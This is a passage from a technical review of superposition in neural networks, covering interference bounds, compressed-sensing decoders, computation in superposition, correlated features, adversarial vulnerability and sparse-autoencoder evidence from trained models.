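The lower limit is therefore the same as before. It also applies when a bias and any increasing activation function follow the readout, because they preserve the order of the readouts. A single neuron reading a binary feature is thus subject to the limit, although Shi and colleagues describe it as not applying to decoders with additional nonlinear computation. Their description is correct for decoders with several steps.

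### Typical inputs

On most inputs the interference has mixed signs and a typical size of √(k/m), as derived earlier. A threshold of 1/2 is then ½√(m/k) standard deviations away from the correct value. A normally distributed error goes that far in a given direction with a probability of at most e^(−m/(8k)). Over all n readouts, the expected number of errors is at most n e^(−m/(8k)), which is 1 when

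m = 8k ln n

The required width now grows in proportion to k instead of k². For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives a limit of 13 active features, compared with a guaranteed limit of two. The exponential overestimates the tail, so the actual error rate at k = 13 is lower than the formula predicts, at about one error per 17 inputs. Doubling the number of dimensions doubles the typical limit but raises the guaranteed limit by a factor of about 1.4.

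The gap comes from rare sets of active features whose contributions to the interference on one readout all have the same sign. For a given feature, the five largest positive overlaps among the other 9,999 add up to about 0.56. Nearly every feature therefore has five others that would cause a false detection if active together, so no guarantee is possible for k = 5 with these directions. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five features, and if the five are random, such an error occurs on roughly one input in 100 million.

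Researchers have proved similar results in compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums. The numbers correspond to the feature values, and the sums correspond to the activations. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Why Gabor Frames?*, analyse one-step thresholding, which computes all the tied readouts and keeps the features whose readouts exceed a threshold in absolute value. Earlier results allowed only about 1/μ active features, a limit known as the "square root bottleneck" because 1/μ is at most about √m. Bajwa and colleagues exceed this limit by assuming that every set of k features is equally likely to be active. The active features can have any values, although their relative sizes matter.

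Their theorem places two conditions on the directions. The coherence μ must be at most 0.1/√(2 ln n), and the average coherence must be at most μ/√m. The average coherence is found by averaging each direction's signed overlaps with all the others, then taking the largest absolute value. A shared component in the directions would violate the second condition because it produces an offset that doesn't cancel. If μ is close to 1/√m and the active values have similar sizes, one-step thresholding finds exactly the right features with probability at least 1 − 6/n, using m of order k log n. Random Gaussian directions have somewhat higher coherence, so the theorem requires m of order k log² n for them when there is no other noise.

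The theorem's constants are too strict for the example with 10,000 features. They require a coherence of at most 0.023, but by the Welch bound, 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.030. The estimate of 13 active features therefore relies on the normal approximation, not this theorem. Bajwa and colleagues say their simulations also suggest a lower threshold than the one in the proof.

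Other work supports the same scaling. The normal approximation assumes that h has length about √k. *Two are better than one* (2011) proves that this holds for most inputs with k up to order m/log n when worst-case and average coherence are small. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) shows that a single threshold recovers random active sets with k up to order m/log m, even when k is much larger than √m. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) extends the guarantees for one-step thresholding to noisy measurements, which would matter if part of the activation vector did not come from the features.

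Unequal feature values make thresholding harder. With ten features active and most values near 1, the noise of about 0.1 can hide a feature with a value of 0.1. Bajwa and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold still avoids false detections but misses active features that are too weak.

### Sparse optimization

A decoder can do better by considering all the features together. Basis pursuit chooses the list of feature values with the smallest total size, |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, among those that would produce the observed activations. This requires knowing all the feature directions. With suitable directions, including random ones, it exactly recovers every input with k active features when m is of order k log(n/k).

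To see why so few dimensions are enough, suppose that two different lists of feature values, each with k active features, produced the same h. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. That can't happen if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, and random directions have this property when m is at least 2k. In principle, h then determines the values uniquely, but finding them by trying every possible set of active features is infeasible, since there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 active features from 10,000.

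Basis pursuit replaces this search with a problem that computers can solve efficiently. Let x be the true list and x + z another list with the same activations, so z₁w₁ + … + zₙwₙ = 0. Changing x to x + z adds |zⱼ| to the total size for each inactive feature and removes at most |zⱼ| for each active one. The true list therefore has the smallest total size if, for every such z, any k features account for less than half of the sum of all |zⱼ|.

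A z concentrated on a few features would violate this condition. No such z exists if the directions satisfy restricted isometry, which means that every combination of a few directions has roughly the length it would have if they were orthogonal. Such a combination can't be close to zero. For random directions, the probability that a given set of 2k directions violates restricted isometry falls exponentially with m. There are at most (en/2k)^(2k) such sets, so m has to grow with the logarithm of that number, which is of order k log(n/k).

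When three feature directions form a triangle in a plane, the only lists of feature values that produce zero activations are multiples of (1, 1, 1). Each feature accounts for a third of such a list's total absolute value, which is less than half, so basis pursuit recovers any single active feature, even a negative one. Two features account for two thirds, so recovery can fail. For example, when features 1 and 2 both have value 1, w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, and basis pursuit returns −1 for feature 3 because the total absolute value is then 1 instead of 2. If we allow only nonnegative values, basis pursuit recovers both active features exactly, whereas the ReLU readout halved their values.

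As with thresholding, some guarantees for basis pursuit hold for most inputs but not all. In *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling*, Candès and Romberg (2006) use m randomly chosen rows of an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have similar magnitudes as the measurements. For any fixed set of k active features, on the order of k log n rows are enough for basis pursuit to recover the features for most combinations of signs.

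A network layer can't run basis pursuit in one step. Each neuron applies a fixed function to one weighted sum, but in basis pursuit the estimate for one feature depends on which other features account for the same activations. For binary features, the lower limit on thresholds implies that no set of such neurons could match the k log(n/k) guarantee when k is large. Iterative methods, such as the algorithm of Olshausen and Field, take many steps and keep track of n estimates. Bajwa and colleagues compare how much computation thresholding and the lasso need, where the lasso is a related optimization method that tolerates noise. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, thresholding takes on the order of ten million operations and the lasso about a trillion.

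### The width bound from compressed sensing

Elhage and colleagues use compressed sensing to argue that a layer needs a width of at least order np ln(1/p), whatever decoder is used. With k = np, this is k ln(n/k), the same order as the width for basis pursuit.

If k of n features are active, there are at least (n/k)^k possible active sets, so identifying one takes at least k log₂(n/k) bits. If noise or rounding limits each activation to a fixed number of bits, the number of dimensions m must be at least of order k log(n/k). Allowing the decoder to fail on half of the sets saves only one bit. This bound requires limited precision, since 2k dimensions would be enough with perfect precision.

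For a fixed p, this bound lets the number of features grow only in proportion to m. With p = 0.001, it allows about 145 features per dimension, up to a constant factor. This is consistent with the exponential capacity that Garg and colleagues prove, because they fix k instead of p. Adding features then makes them rarer on average, so the bound grows only with the logarithm of n.

The bound does not imply that a layer can reach this capacity in one step. A single threshold needs nearly k² dimensions to work on every input. On typical inputs, it can reach the same order as the bound if we allow a number of errors proportional to k. Setting n e^(−m/(8k)) equal to δk, where δ is a small fraction, gives m = 8k ln(n/(δk)). In the 10,000-feature example, allowing one false detection per ten active features raises the limit on k only from 13 to 14.

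### Reading features again in later layers

Garg and colleagues point out that a layer with m neurons contains only m readouts. When the number of features n is larger than m, the layer can't give each feature its own neuron, so it has to transform many of them at once.

Suppose that each layer moves every feature to a new random direction. A single m × m matrix can do this by combining two operations. It projects h onto all n old directions, then adds up the new directions scaled by the results. Each projection has noise of about √(k/m), and the matrix writes the noise of all n projections into the new activations, including that of inactive features. A readout from the next layer picks up n such terms, each reduced by an overlap of about 1/√m, for a total of

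√(nk)/m

With n = 10,000 features, k = 10 of them active, and d = 1,000 dimensions, √(nk)/d is about 0.32. Including the interference from the active features and the error from the first reading, the noise rises from 0.1 at the first reading to 0.35 at the second and 1.15 at the third, where it exceeds the signal. With ten million features, the noise would be about 0.1 at the first reading and 10 at the second. The number of features barely affects how well the first layer can read them, but passing them on through projections requires a width well above √(nk).

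Copying the activations unchanged would add no noise. Thresholding all n readouts before writing them would also stop noise from accumulating, apart from occasional false detections, but it would take n neurons.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) avoid the extra neurons by using binary codes. They assign each feature a random set of about log n neurons, and its direction has ones at those neurons and zeros elsewhere. The correct activation of every neuron is then a whole number, so if the noise on each neuron is below 1/4, a few ReLU steps can remove it without reading out individual features.

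The noise determines how wide the layer must be. An active feature shares neurons with about n(log n)²/m other features, and each of those gets a false readout of about 1/log n. Each writes to a given neuron with probability about (log n)/m, so the neuron receives noise of order n(log n)²/m². This noise is small enough if m is a sufficiently large multiple of √n log n. If at most two features are active, the layer can then permute the features in any way without errors, and further layers can repeat the process.

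### Why computing takes more width than storing

Adler and Shavit also show that no design can use much less width for this task. An architecture that can carry out any of the n! rearrangements of n features must specify the chosen one in its weights, which takes about n log₂ n bits. A fixed number of m × m matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight holds order m² bits, so m must be at least of order √(n log n). Storing the same features takes only order log n dimensions if the number active is fixed.

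For example, specifying an arbitrary order of ten million features takes about 218 million bits, while a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 8 bits per weight holds 8 million. The limit applies to architectures that must be able to perform every rearrangement. A particular rearrangement may take far fewer bits to specify, and leaving all the features in place takes almost none.

The same difference appears when a layer computes new features. For binary features, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise, so one neuron could detect French text that mentions a dog. With one neuron for each pair, 10,000 features would take about 50 million neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that a layer can reuse the same weights for unrelated pairs if few features are active.

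One of Adler and Shavit's methods gives each requested pair its own code of neurons and sends both inputs to that code. With a bias of −1, these neurons respond strongly only if both inputs are active. Combined with other methods for features that belong to many pairs, this method can compute q requested pairs with order √q · log q neurons when at most two inputs are active. The counting argument gives a lower limit of order √(q log q) neurons, so a layer with m neurons can compute at most order m²/log m such pairs. This limit applies when the outputs must appear in a specified order, and it is weaker for unordered outputs.

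Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider a layer that checks all pairs of features at once to see whether both features in each pair are active. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. To read a pair, they average the neurons connected to both of its features, which dilutes the effect of other active features. If the input features already share dimensions, their theorem gives a width of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, although the paper's abstract gives n^(2/3).

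A width of √n for about n²/2 outputs is below Adler and Shavit's limit, which would be slightly above n for that many outputs. The two results are compatible because, as Shi and colleagues point out, they concern different tasks. Computing all pairs is one fixed function, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute or in what order.

Computation also requires more accurate readouts than detection does. Hänni and colleagues show that even when a threshold can tell whether each of two features is active, the gap between active and inactive readouts may be too small for any single ReLU layer to make their combination separable. They therefore require every readout to be within a fixed error ε of its correct value. This error can grow exponentially over repeated computations, so they insert a correction layer after each one. The resulting network has twice as many layers as the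 circuit it runs and a width of n^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of binary features per circuit layer. It can run the circuit on nearly all inputs that keep at most k of these features active throughout.

These widths describe how the requirements grow, but they omit factors that can be very large. Shi and colleagues note that one of the constructions for all pairs includes a factor of (log n)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million features, using base-2 logarithms. Extending Adler and Shavit's construction to k active inputs requires another factor of order k2^k log n, and k2^k alone is about 10,000 when k is 10.

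## Inputs that break the assumption of rare, independent features

The estimates for typical inputs assume that every feature is rare and that the active features are a random sample of all features. In real data, features often appear together, and some are active much of the time. An adversary can also construct inputs that ordinary data would never contain.

### Rare features that appear together

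Two features can each be rare and still tend to appear together. For example, "December" and "Christmas" might each occur in one text in a hundred, but a text that contains one often contains the other.

An antipodal pair of binary features, read with a ReLU, makes errors only when both are active, and its expected squared error is twice the probability of that. For two features with the same p, this probability can range from zero to p:

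| Relationship | Probability that both are active | Error of the pair | Error at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | p² | 2p² | 0.0002 |
| Always together | p | 2p | 0.02 |

Storing only one of the features gives an error of p, or 0.01 here. So if the features always appear together, the antipodal pair has twice the error of storing just one. Making both features rarer doesn't change this ratio, because both errors are proportional to p. A better decoder doesn't help either, because the two directions cancel whenever the features appear, so h is always zero.

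More generally, storing both features is better than dropping feature 2 only if feature 1 is active on fewer than half of the inputs where feature 2 is active. Independent rare features easily meet this condition, but correlated ones can fail it however rare they are.

Correlation also matters when all the overlaps are small. Take the earlier example of 10,000 binary features in 1,000 dimensions with p = 0.001, and suppose the features come in 100 groups of 100, with all the features in a group active or inactive together. The average number of active features per input is still 10, but about 90% of inputs have none and most of the rest have 100. With random directions and a threshold of 0.5, the average number of false detections per input is about 57, compared with 0.06 for independent features.

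### How training arranges correlated features

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model on both correlated and mutually exclusive features. In each correlated set, a single random draw determines whether the features are all zero or all active, and the active features take independent values between 0 and 1. In each mutually exclusive set, at most one feature is active at a time.

With two correlated sets of two features in two dimensions, the model made the features within each set orthogonal. The best such arrangement is two antipodal pairs, each with one feature from each set. Since the sets are independent, each pair has an expected loss of p²/3, as calculated earlier. If each pair instead contained two features from the same set, they would interfere every time that set was active, and the loss would be p/3. At p = 0.05 this is 20 times higher, even though the four directions are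 the same.

The pattern also appeared in a larger model with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions. Directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, while directions from different sets overlapped. If real networks do this too, the features active on one kind of input might barely interfere with each other, even in a layer that represents far more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that researchers could then study such inputs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most.

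Three correlated pairs cannot all be orthogonal in two dimensions. The model then placed the two features of each pair side by side, and it merged more of the pairs as p rose:

| Probability that a feature is active | Arrangement of the three pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.05 | Hexagon with six separate directions |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
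| Above about 0.5 | Equivalent to PCA |

Merging a pair of features keeps their principal component, which is proportional to x₁ + x₂, and loses the difference between their values. If the two features are always active together and the pair has one dimension to itself, merging has an expected loss of p/12, a quarter of the loss from putting them in opposite directions. But merging loses the difference every time the pair is active, so making the features rarer doesn't reduce this error relative to their variance. Separate directions preserve some of the difference, but they cause more interference when several pairs are active at once, which rarely happens if p is small.

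By contrast, given two pairs of mutually exclusive features in two dimensions, the model placed the features of each pair in opposite directions. Since the two are never active together, a ReLU recovers both exactly. This works even if the features aren't rare and one or the other is active on every input, each with probability p = 1/2.

These results come from a few small models, and Elhage and colleagues say the results are far from a comprehensive theory of features that are not both uniform and independent.

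### Overlap that helps the readout

In a merged pair, the interference can be useful. Suppose that two binary features always appear together and have the same direction, with squared length 1/2. The tied readout of feature 1 is then

x₁/2 + x₂/2

The second term is interference, but it supplies exactly the missing half of the signal, so the readout is correct on every input.

Prieto and colleagues generalise this to n features whose values vary within an m-dimensional subspace, which means that m combinations of them determine all the rest. The best linear model projects the list of feature values onto that subspace, and the entries of its projection matrix are the dot products wᵢ · wⱼ. A list that already lies in the subspace doesn't change, so the readout of feature i is xᵢ (measuring all values from their means). The signal accounts for |wᵢ|²xᵢ of this, which leaves

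interference = (1 − |wᵢ|²) xᵢ

The interference is proportional to the value being read and adds to it, so the weights can be smaller. The squared lengths of the directions add up to m, whereas filtering interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about 1, whose squared lengths add up to about n. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the solution that uses correlation.

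Prieto and colleagues trained a ReLU model on 12 features with a circular pattern of correlations. The model relied on these correlations only when it had fewer than six dimensions, too few for antipodal pairs. It then arranged the feature directions in a circle, as a linear model does. With six to ten dimensions it used antipodal pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

The next experiments used real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a ReLU model was trained to reconstruct this list from fewer dimensions. With 200 dimensions, the directions for words with related meanings formed visible clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, as they do when PCA is applied directly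 to the word data. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the one for "December", so the presence of "December" raised the readout for "Christmas". If a text names all twelve months, their contributions to this readout cancel.

This explains why related features might sit close together in language models. The usual account treats interference only as noise and does not predict this. But placing related features close together does not let a layer store more independent values. If a text mentions December but not Christmas, the shared part of the readout is misleading, and the model still needs a ReLU and a negative bias to remove it. In the word data, a modest number of shared topics accounts for much of the variation, so such errors are small enough to be worth the space saved. In the correlated pairs of Elhage and colleagues, the difference between the two values is a large part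 of the variation, so merging them causes larger errors.

### Features that are active much of the time

Suppose that one feature is active with probability q, much larger than the p of the others, and has values of the same size. With random directions, its overlap with any readout has a mean square of 1/m, so it adds qs²/m to the mean squared interference on every readout. This is as much as q/p rare features add. The noise becomes

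s√((k + q)/m)

where k counts only the rare features. Since q can't exceed 1, a single frequent feature of ordinary size has at most the effect of one more active feature. In the 10,000-feature example with k = 10, it raises the noise from 0.100 to 0.105. If its value is also constant, it only adds a constant offset to each readout, which the bias can remove.

The interference is worse if the frequent feature also has large values. If it were active on every input with values ten times as large as those of other features, it would add as much noise as 100 other active features, and the noise would rise to 0.33. A bias can remove the average of this interference, but not the part that varies with the feature's value.

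If the frequent feature gets its own dimension, the other features share 999 dimensions instead of 1,000, which raises their noise by only 0.05%. The dedicated dimension lowers the net noise on the other readouts once q exceeds k/(m − 1), which is about 0.01 in the example, or ten times the probability for a typical feature.

In a small group, a frequent feature can rule out sharing. Under the condition for antipodal pairs, a rare binary feature can usefully share a dimension with an independent frequent one only if the frequent one is active on fewer than half of all inputs, no matter how rare the other is.

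The same pressure appears in the pentagon experiment of Elhage and colleagues, where one feature was more frequent and the other four directions moved away from it. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap, so each feature disturbs its two neighbours whenever it is active. A more frequent feature disturbs them more often, so reducing that overlap is worthwhile even though the other four directions end up closer together.

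There is some evidence that small transformers avoid superposition when their features are not sparse. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) studied models that reverse or sort short sequences. To estimate the number of features, they computed each sparse autoencoder feature's share of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares. By this measure, a hundred features with equal shares count as 100, but many weak features add only slightly to the count when a few others dominate.

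By this measure the models used about 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the activations to fewer dimensions than that, the models used fewer features instead of fitting more into each dimension, and accuracy eventually collapsed. They think this is probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input, but they did not test that by varying sparsity.

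### How an adversary combines overlaps

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly to matter to a person, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Most features are inactive on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can activate all of them slightly and choose the signs so that their interference adds up.

Suppose that the adversary adds δⱼ to the value of each feature j, with δ₁² + … + δₙ² at most λ². The readout of an inactive feature i then changes by Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)δⱼ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is largest when every δⱼ is proportional to wᵢ · wⱼ. For random directions, changing only the other features can then shift the readout by

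λ√(n/m)

This expression does not contain p. However rare the features are on ordinary data, the largest possible shift is the same.

In the 10,000-feature example, λ = 0.16 is enough to raise the readout of an inactive feature i from 0 to 0.5. This typically changes each of the other features' values by only about 0.0016, and the whole change is about 5% as long as an input with ten active features. Without overlaps, the adversary would have to change feature i itself by 0.5, which is about three times as long as the whole change here.

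This assumes that the adversary can set feature values directly. An attacker who changes pixels can do so only to the extent that small changes to the image move many features by small, controllable amounts. But Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can exploit overlaps at every layer of a deep network, so errors can accumulate.

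### Vulnerability in toy models

To test this in their toy model, Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to 10% of the average length of an input. Attacks found by gradient descent worked poorly on very sparse inputs, because most ReLUs output zero and their gradient was also zero. So they calculated the best attack on each feature from the overlaps and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of represented features per dimension. The calculation predicts roughly this, since the squared shift is proportional to the total squared overlap, which for a tight frame equals the number of features per dimension.

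Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models with p between 1 and 0.1 and attacked them with a more standard method, a single gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dropped sharply where the models stored features in antipodal pairs. They don't explain this drop, and the number of features per dimension doesn't predict it, so the arrangement of the overlaps must matter too. They also varied superposition only by changing p, which changes the test inputs as well. They argue that this should lead them to underestimate the effect, because rarer features leave fewer ReLUs open to attack.

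Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which the correct answer can be recomputed after an attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network compresses this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes one score per class from the result. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer and leaves the correct answer unchanged.

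To move the answer from class s to class t, an attack has to increase the difference between their scores. Because the network is linear, the most efficient way to do this is to change each input in proportion to

v · (wₜ − wₛ)

where v is the direction that the input adds to the activations and wₜ and wₛ are the readout directions of the two classes. Attacks found by gradient search had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. That is a weak test of superposition, however, since in a linear network the gradient of the score difference points in exactly this direction.

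The stronger evidence comes from a control without superposition. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. Any change to the input large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed steadily lowered accuracy under attack. In this task, interference is enough to create adversarial examples.

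### Why attacks transfer between models

An attack designed for one network often works on another that was trained separately. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could explain this if correlations in the data lead different networks to arrange their features in similar ways.

Stevinson and colleagues tested how correlations between inputs affect whether attacks transfer between networks, using seven classes in two dimensions. The best attack depends only on dot products between directions, so two networks have the same best attack if their arrangements differ only by a rotation. With independent inputs, the classes were arranged differently in each training run, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, the paired classes became orthogonal but the rest of the arrangement could vary, and 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the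 classes in a circle, the order of the directions was nearly always the same, and 98% transferred.

### Attacks on trained image classifiers

Researchers usually don't know an image classifier's features or their directions. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the final layer, where the weights include a readout direction for each class. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. If interference shapes an attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car, the attack should also change the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. The change in each score should depend on how that class's direction overlaps with the difference between the car and truck directions.

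When ten classes of images were represented in two dimensions, the predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. On a dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. A similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer when strong weight decay confined most of the variation in the activations to a few dimensions.

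These correlations describe how attacks change the scores of other classes, not how often attacks succeed. The effect was strongest in unusual networks, which had two dimensions for ten classes and classified only 59% of normal images correctly, compared with 89% for networks with ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary. An attacker will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and in a wide network that may be something other than superposition.

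Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier. In its last group of layers, about 126 autoencoder features were active on a normal image and 351, or 2.8 times as many, on an image altered by a strong multi-step attack. A weaker single-step attack barely changed the number. The increase is consistent with an attack that activates many interfering features, but an autoencoder fitted to normal images may need more features to describe any unusual activation vector.

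### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to give correct answers on attacked inputs. If superposition causes vulnerability, such training should reduce superposition. It did in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but eliminating superposition entirely required attacks 80% as long as a normal input. Gorton and Lewis trained their toy models on equal parts normal and attacked inputs, and these models also represented fewer features. In the models they compared directly, average interference between features was about twice as high after ordinary training as after adversarial training.

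*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* examines which features adversarial training removes. It uses the same toy model, with 30 features scaled up to a maximum value of 6 and 70 scaled down to a maximum of 0.2. At every level of sparsity tested, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training kept all 100 at p = 0.12 and p = 0.10.

The weak features, however, had little chance of surviving. Each attack was 10% as long as an average input. Strong features account for most of an input's length, so with these settings an attack's length was roughly 1, several times the largest possible value of a weak feature. An attack that size could easily erase or imitate a weak feature. The result shows that adversarial training drops features smaller than the attack, but it provides little evidence about features that differ only in how much they overlap.

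The evidence from trained image networks conflicts. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders with a fixed number of active features reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition because they know of no other change that would have the same effect.

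Bereska and colleagues used their entropy measure on networks of many sizes and found that adversarial training could increase or decrease the number of features. The number as much as doubled with two classes of images and fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images in ten classes, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defense against adversarial inputs, while one without it has to drop some.

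The two ResNet results might be compatible. ImageNet has far more classes, so the same network has less capacity to spare, and Bereska and colleagues would expect it to lose features. But the studies used different measures, neither of which captures overlap between features directly. The entropy measure depends on the autoencoder's settings, and a higher feature count doesn't require more overlap if it stays below the number of dimensions.

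The increases count against the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They do not rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability, because a network could represent more features and still reduce the overlaps an attacker can use. To settle that question, researchers would have to directly change the amount of superposition in a trained network and measure how its robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing so.

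## Evidence from trained networks

Researchers choose the features of a toy model, so they can check every overlap and readout, but the features of a trained network are usually unknown. Shi and colleagues explain that researchers have to estimate these features from the activations or weights, and can usually check the estimates only indirectly. One check is to test whether a written description of a feature is enough to predict which inputs activate it. Evidence that few features are active, that their directions barely overlap, or that a readout works despite the interference is therefore no more reliable than these estimates.

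### Counting active features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually make this count with a sparse autoencoder, which assumes that activations are sums of feature directions and tries to learn those directions from a large sample of activations. Each of its units, called latents, takes the dot product of h with its own readout direction, adds a bias, and applies an activation function that leaves most latents at zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds h by scaling a second set of directions, one per latent, by the latents' values and adding them up. Training adjusts both sets of directions to keep the rebuilt activations close to the originals while few latents are nonzero. If the network stores sparse features as directions, researchers hope that each latent will learn the direction of one feature.

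In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model with 2,304 dimensions. Between 80 and 320 latents were active per token, so the average latent fired on 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) used 512 to 131,072 latents on models that turn whole texts into vectors, with 32 to 128 active per text.

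Researchers chose these numbers, so they don't directly support sparsity. Many autoencoders keep a preset number of latents active, and others apply a penalty that researchers adjust until they get the number they want. An autoencoder set to 80 active latents will have about 80 on a given token, whether the network itself uses 20 features there or 2,000.

A large dictionary makes sparse descriptions easy to find, even for a vector with no features, and this complicates the evidence from reconstruction quality. With 160 latents active, one of the autoencoders accounted for 85% of the variance in Gemma's activations, which might suggest that the activations are sparse sums. But a vector pointing in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions can also be partly reconstructed from 73,728 random unit vectors. The squares of its 160 largest positive dot products with them add up to about 0.69. The sum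 of those 160 unit vectors, weighted by their dot products and then rescaled, accounts for 0.69/1.69, or about 41%, of the random vector's squared length.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on real activations. They randomly chose the directions used to reconstruct h, kept them fixed, and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. The autoencoder still accounted for 58% of the variance, though learned directions clearly do better.

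### Autoencoders that stay close to a random start

In another baseline, Korznikov and colleagues let these directions move during training but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. On the usual tests, the resulting autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
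| Predicting activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second test, a language model is given the texts that activate a latent most and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5. The last test changes latents to make the model being studied place Paris in Japan, for example, and checks whether it still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

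The baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the scores for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, but detection from one latent still scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as with full training. Training does find something, then, but the standard tests barely detect it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of those tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

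They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active per input. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder found almost none, although they reconstructed about two thirds of the variance. The fourth type, which keeps exactly 20 latents active on every input, found 99.9%. When some features were far more common than others, the first three types found 7% to 9% and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones.

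This setting is difficult because the interference noise, √(k/m), is 0.45. Even with the true directions, a tied readout with a threshold of 0.5 would produce about 400 false detections per input. Real networks may be easier. But if autoencoders also find common features first in real networks, their firing frequencies are least informative about the rare features that the case for superposition depends on.

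Even if taken at face value, the counts from Gemma would not show that projection works. Projection requires the number of active features to be small compared with the dimension m, not just compared with the total of 73,728. With random directions and active values near 1, 80 active features in 2,304 dimensions give noise of about 0.19, and a threshold of 0.5 would produce about 270 false detections per token. The earlier estimate for typical inputs, m = 8k ln n, allows only about 26 active features. Either the network has fewer active features than the autoencoder has active latents, or it arranges them better than at random, or its readouts tolerate many errors, and the count alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

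### Latents that fire on many tokens

Some latents are active too often to count as sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. To test whether dense latents are a side effect of training the autoencoder, they took an autoencoder for Gemma's last layer, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents' directions from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder again learned many dense latents. The frequent firing therefore reflects something in the activations themselves.

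Some of these latents have recognizable roles. One group tracks how far the current token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Another raises or lowers the scores of words that begin with a particular letter. The latent for R, for example, fires on 16% of tokens. Every token has a position, so a feature for position is hard to make sparse, at least if the network stores it as a single quantity.

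Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. These pairs resemble the antipodal pairs in the toy models, but each may represent a single quantity rather than two features sharing a dimension. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. Counting such a pair as two features would overstate how many features the layer represents.

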